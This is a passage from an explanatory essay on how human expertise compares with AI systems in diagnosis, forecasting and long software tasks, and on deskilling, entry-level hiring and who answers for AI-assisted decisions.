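The doctors specialised in internal medicine, not emergency care, and, like the model, they worked only from text. A nurse had already looked at each patient and chosen what to write down. Nobody acted on the answers, so the test didn't measure how well the doctors or the model would choose what to do next while a patient gets worse. Models of the same generation also did worse than fully qualified doctors on script concordance questions, which test judgment of how far a new fact should change an opinion.

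Forecasting questions ask about events that have not yet happened, so AI models cannot have seen the answers, a common concern with other tests. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly tests its professional forecasters against bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. Results vary so much from question to question that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93 percent of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

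Although the teams tied, the best professionals still outperformed every bot. Professionals took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. The bots also varied greatly. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so an organisation that picked a bot without checking its record could do much worse than the tie suggests.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from another test. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024, so the models are competing against old human results. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding. According to its *Not So Fast*, its forecasters barely changed their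 forecasts when dramatic news came without any signal from the US central bank, and they were right. It says an AI that follows market prices "structurally cannot" show such restraint. This is a fair example of knowing what to ignore, which the weaker bail judges did badly. But it is a single example from an interested party, and a forecasting system need not follow market prices. The company also cited the large leads that Metaculus's professionals had held, but those leads had gone by the summer.

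### A day's work, and who steers it

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task they can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and reached up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026, on new and harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

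The number of hours is much less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's earlier figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible error in the human times could make the lengths too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, the true figure for an estimate of 27 hours could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

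METR also set tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and that, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Designing a test involves deciding what is worth measuring, which is close to Schön's problem setting. The test-design result is the clearest sign in METR's results of something people still do better, though the staff may have known which designs came from a machine.

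Everyday work is harder for AI than tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's figures. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times longer than OpenAI recorded and 41 times longer than Google recorded. Part of the gap may reflect different ways of measuring a task, but real jobs also involve unclear aims and other people's half-finished work.

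In October 2026, Google DeepMind disclosed that AI wrote most of its production code but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. At the time, the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. By 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, since an engineer who steers an AI may get far more done. The 88 percent figure describes how the company works, and it combines changes where a person had to fix the AI's work with changes where a person told it what to build.

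Few of these comparisons come close to the urgent, changing situations that people are supposed to keep.

| Test | What the AI worked on | Did the situation unfold while it worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | Facts on file about real defendants | No, researchers compared the outcomes afterwards |
| Emergency diagnosis | Real patients' records | Only on paper, in three stages |
| Forecasting | Events that had not happened yet | Events were still open, but forecasters did not act in them |
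| METR's tasks | Self-contained work, mostly software | Generally not |
| Google DeepMind's code | The company's daily work | Yes, but with no comparison group |

Forecasting offers the closest thing to a fair comparison between people and AI systems on new and unsettled questions, and the best human and AI teams perform equally well at it. Nobody has run a comparable test of current models against professionals in situations where someone must also act and live with the consequences, such as in an emergency ward or a city during a blackout.

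### Experts who direct machines

Rousse and Scapini argue that expertise is turning into what they call orchestration. Orchestrators direct AI systems, judge work that they might not have been able to do themselves, and take responsibility for it. Rousse and Scapini expect practitioners to pass through three stages. In "awakening", people realise that their old intuition no longer fits the job. In "calibration", they learn where the AI is reliable by trying it on low-risk work and checking the results. In "reimagination", they ask whether the job should keep its present form.

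Their one extended case is "Maya", an accountant at a restaurant chain, whom one of them met through consulting. Her managers gave her three months to build a live analysis of revenue in Power BI, a program she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT, but it didn't work. She made progress when she began asking which steps to take and checking every result against her own spreadsheets and the firm's accounts. "Sometimes AI gives me results for the whole fiscal year," she said, when she had wanted particular days. Other accountants in a WhatsApp group helped when ChatGPT kept repeating itself without solving the problem, and a financial controller in Mexico City showed her how to structure the data.

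Maya could supervise work she couldn't have done herself because she had reliable figures to compare with ChatGPT's output. She knew less than ChatGPT about programming but more about restaurant accounts, so in the terms of the meta-analysis, she was the stronger party on the part she was judging. An orchestrator with no such figures would be more like the people who tried to correct the AI on hotel reviews. Rousse and Scapini say that orchestrators need experience in their own field, but they don't measure how often such people catch a system's errors or reject its good results, and these rates can't be estimated from one success chosen by the consultants.

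Supervision also erodes the skill it depends on. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to take over when something abnormal happens, so the operator needs more skill than before but gets less practice. A 2025 study in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that skill can decline quickly. After experienced doctors began using AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes could explain some of the fall.

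### The first rung

Newcomers may never get the practice, because juniors have traditionally learned on routine cases, which employers hand to AI first. Under a heading about "the vanishing bottom rung", Rousse and Scapini ask where future orchestrators will come from if firms stop hiring beginners. Their worry follows from the Dreyfus model, in which instruction cannot replace experience with real cases.

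One proposal is an apprenticeship that includes AI. A trainee accountant would compare the AI's reconciliations with known examples, diagnose its failures, and hear from a mentor why a given result was good or bad, rather than do every reconciliation by hand. The trainee could see far more cases this way than in an ordinary first job. Nobody has yet followed such trainees to see whether they develop an expert's sense that something is wrong. Employers would also have to pay for training that their competitors could skip.

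The evidence on jobs is mixed. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The title of their study begins "No Widespread Displacement", but AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) described entry-level employment as "down 19%" in its headline, which makes a gap between groups sound like a fall. In October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had dropped further in exposed occupations since late 2022, without a discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

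These occupations also have more in common than exposure to AI. Software firms, for instance, hired heavily in 2021 and then cut back when interest rates rose. The French and Stanford figures fit the worry about apprenticeships, since employers who keep their senior staff and hire fewer juniors would produce this pattern. But the figures don't yet establish that AI is the main cause, and they can't show what the juniors who weren't hired would have learned.

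### Answering for the result

None of the evidence on accuracy shows who should be responsible. Rousse and Scapini treat delivering a piece of work as a promise. Someone who delivers software promises that it will do what the client needs, and that they will repair it, listen to complaints and make amends if it fails. Rousse and Scapini leave open whether a machine could one day manage such dealings convincingly. But they argue that people still shouldn't hand over all responsibility, because doing so would create the kind of bureaucracy Hannah Arendt described, where there is "nobody left with whom one can argue".

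Accountability is a reason to keep people in charge even if they aren't better at the task. A defendant may reasonably want a human judge who must listen and give reasons, even if an algorithm would predict more accurately. But in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, leaving the decision to judges meant 2.4 percentage points more misconduct, which affected victims and courts. People who defend human control on grounds of accountability should say how much more error they would accept for it, instead of assuming that the accountable person is also more accurate.

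Making people accountable doesn't ensure that they use their own judgement either. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that it reduces judges' liability for mistakes, since a judge can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Public scrutiny made them more cautious but not more accurate, since misconduct hardly changed, and they returned to their usual habits shortly after the vote.

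The person accountable for a decision also doesn't have to be the one who makes it. After the blackout, Waymo's managers apologised at a public hearing for what its driverless cars had done. A hospital could likewise let an AI system diagnose a patient and still name a doctor who must explain the diagnosis to the patient, has the power to change it, and faces the consequences if it is wrong.
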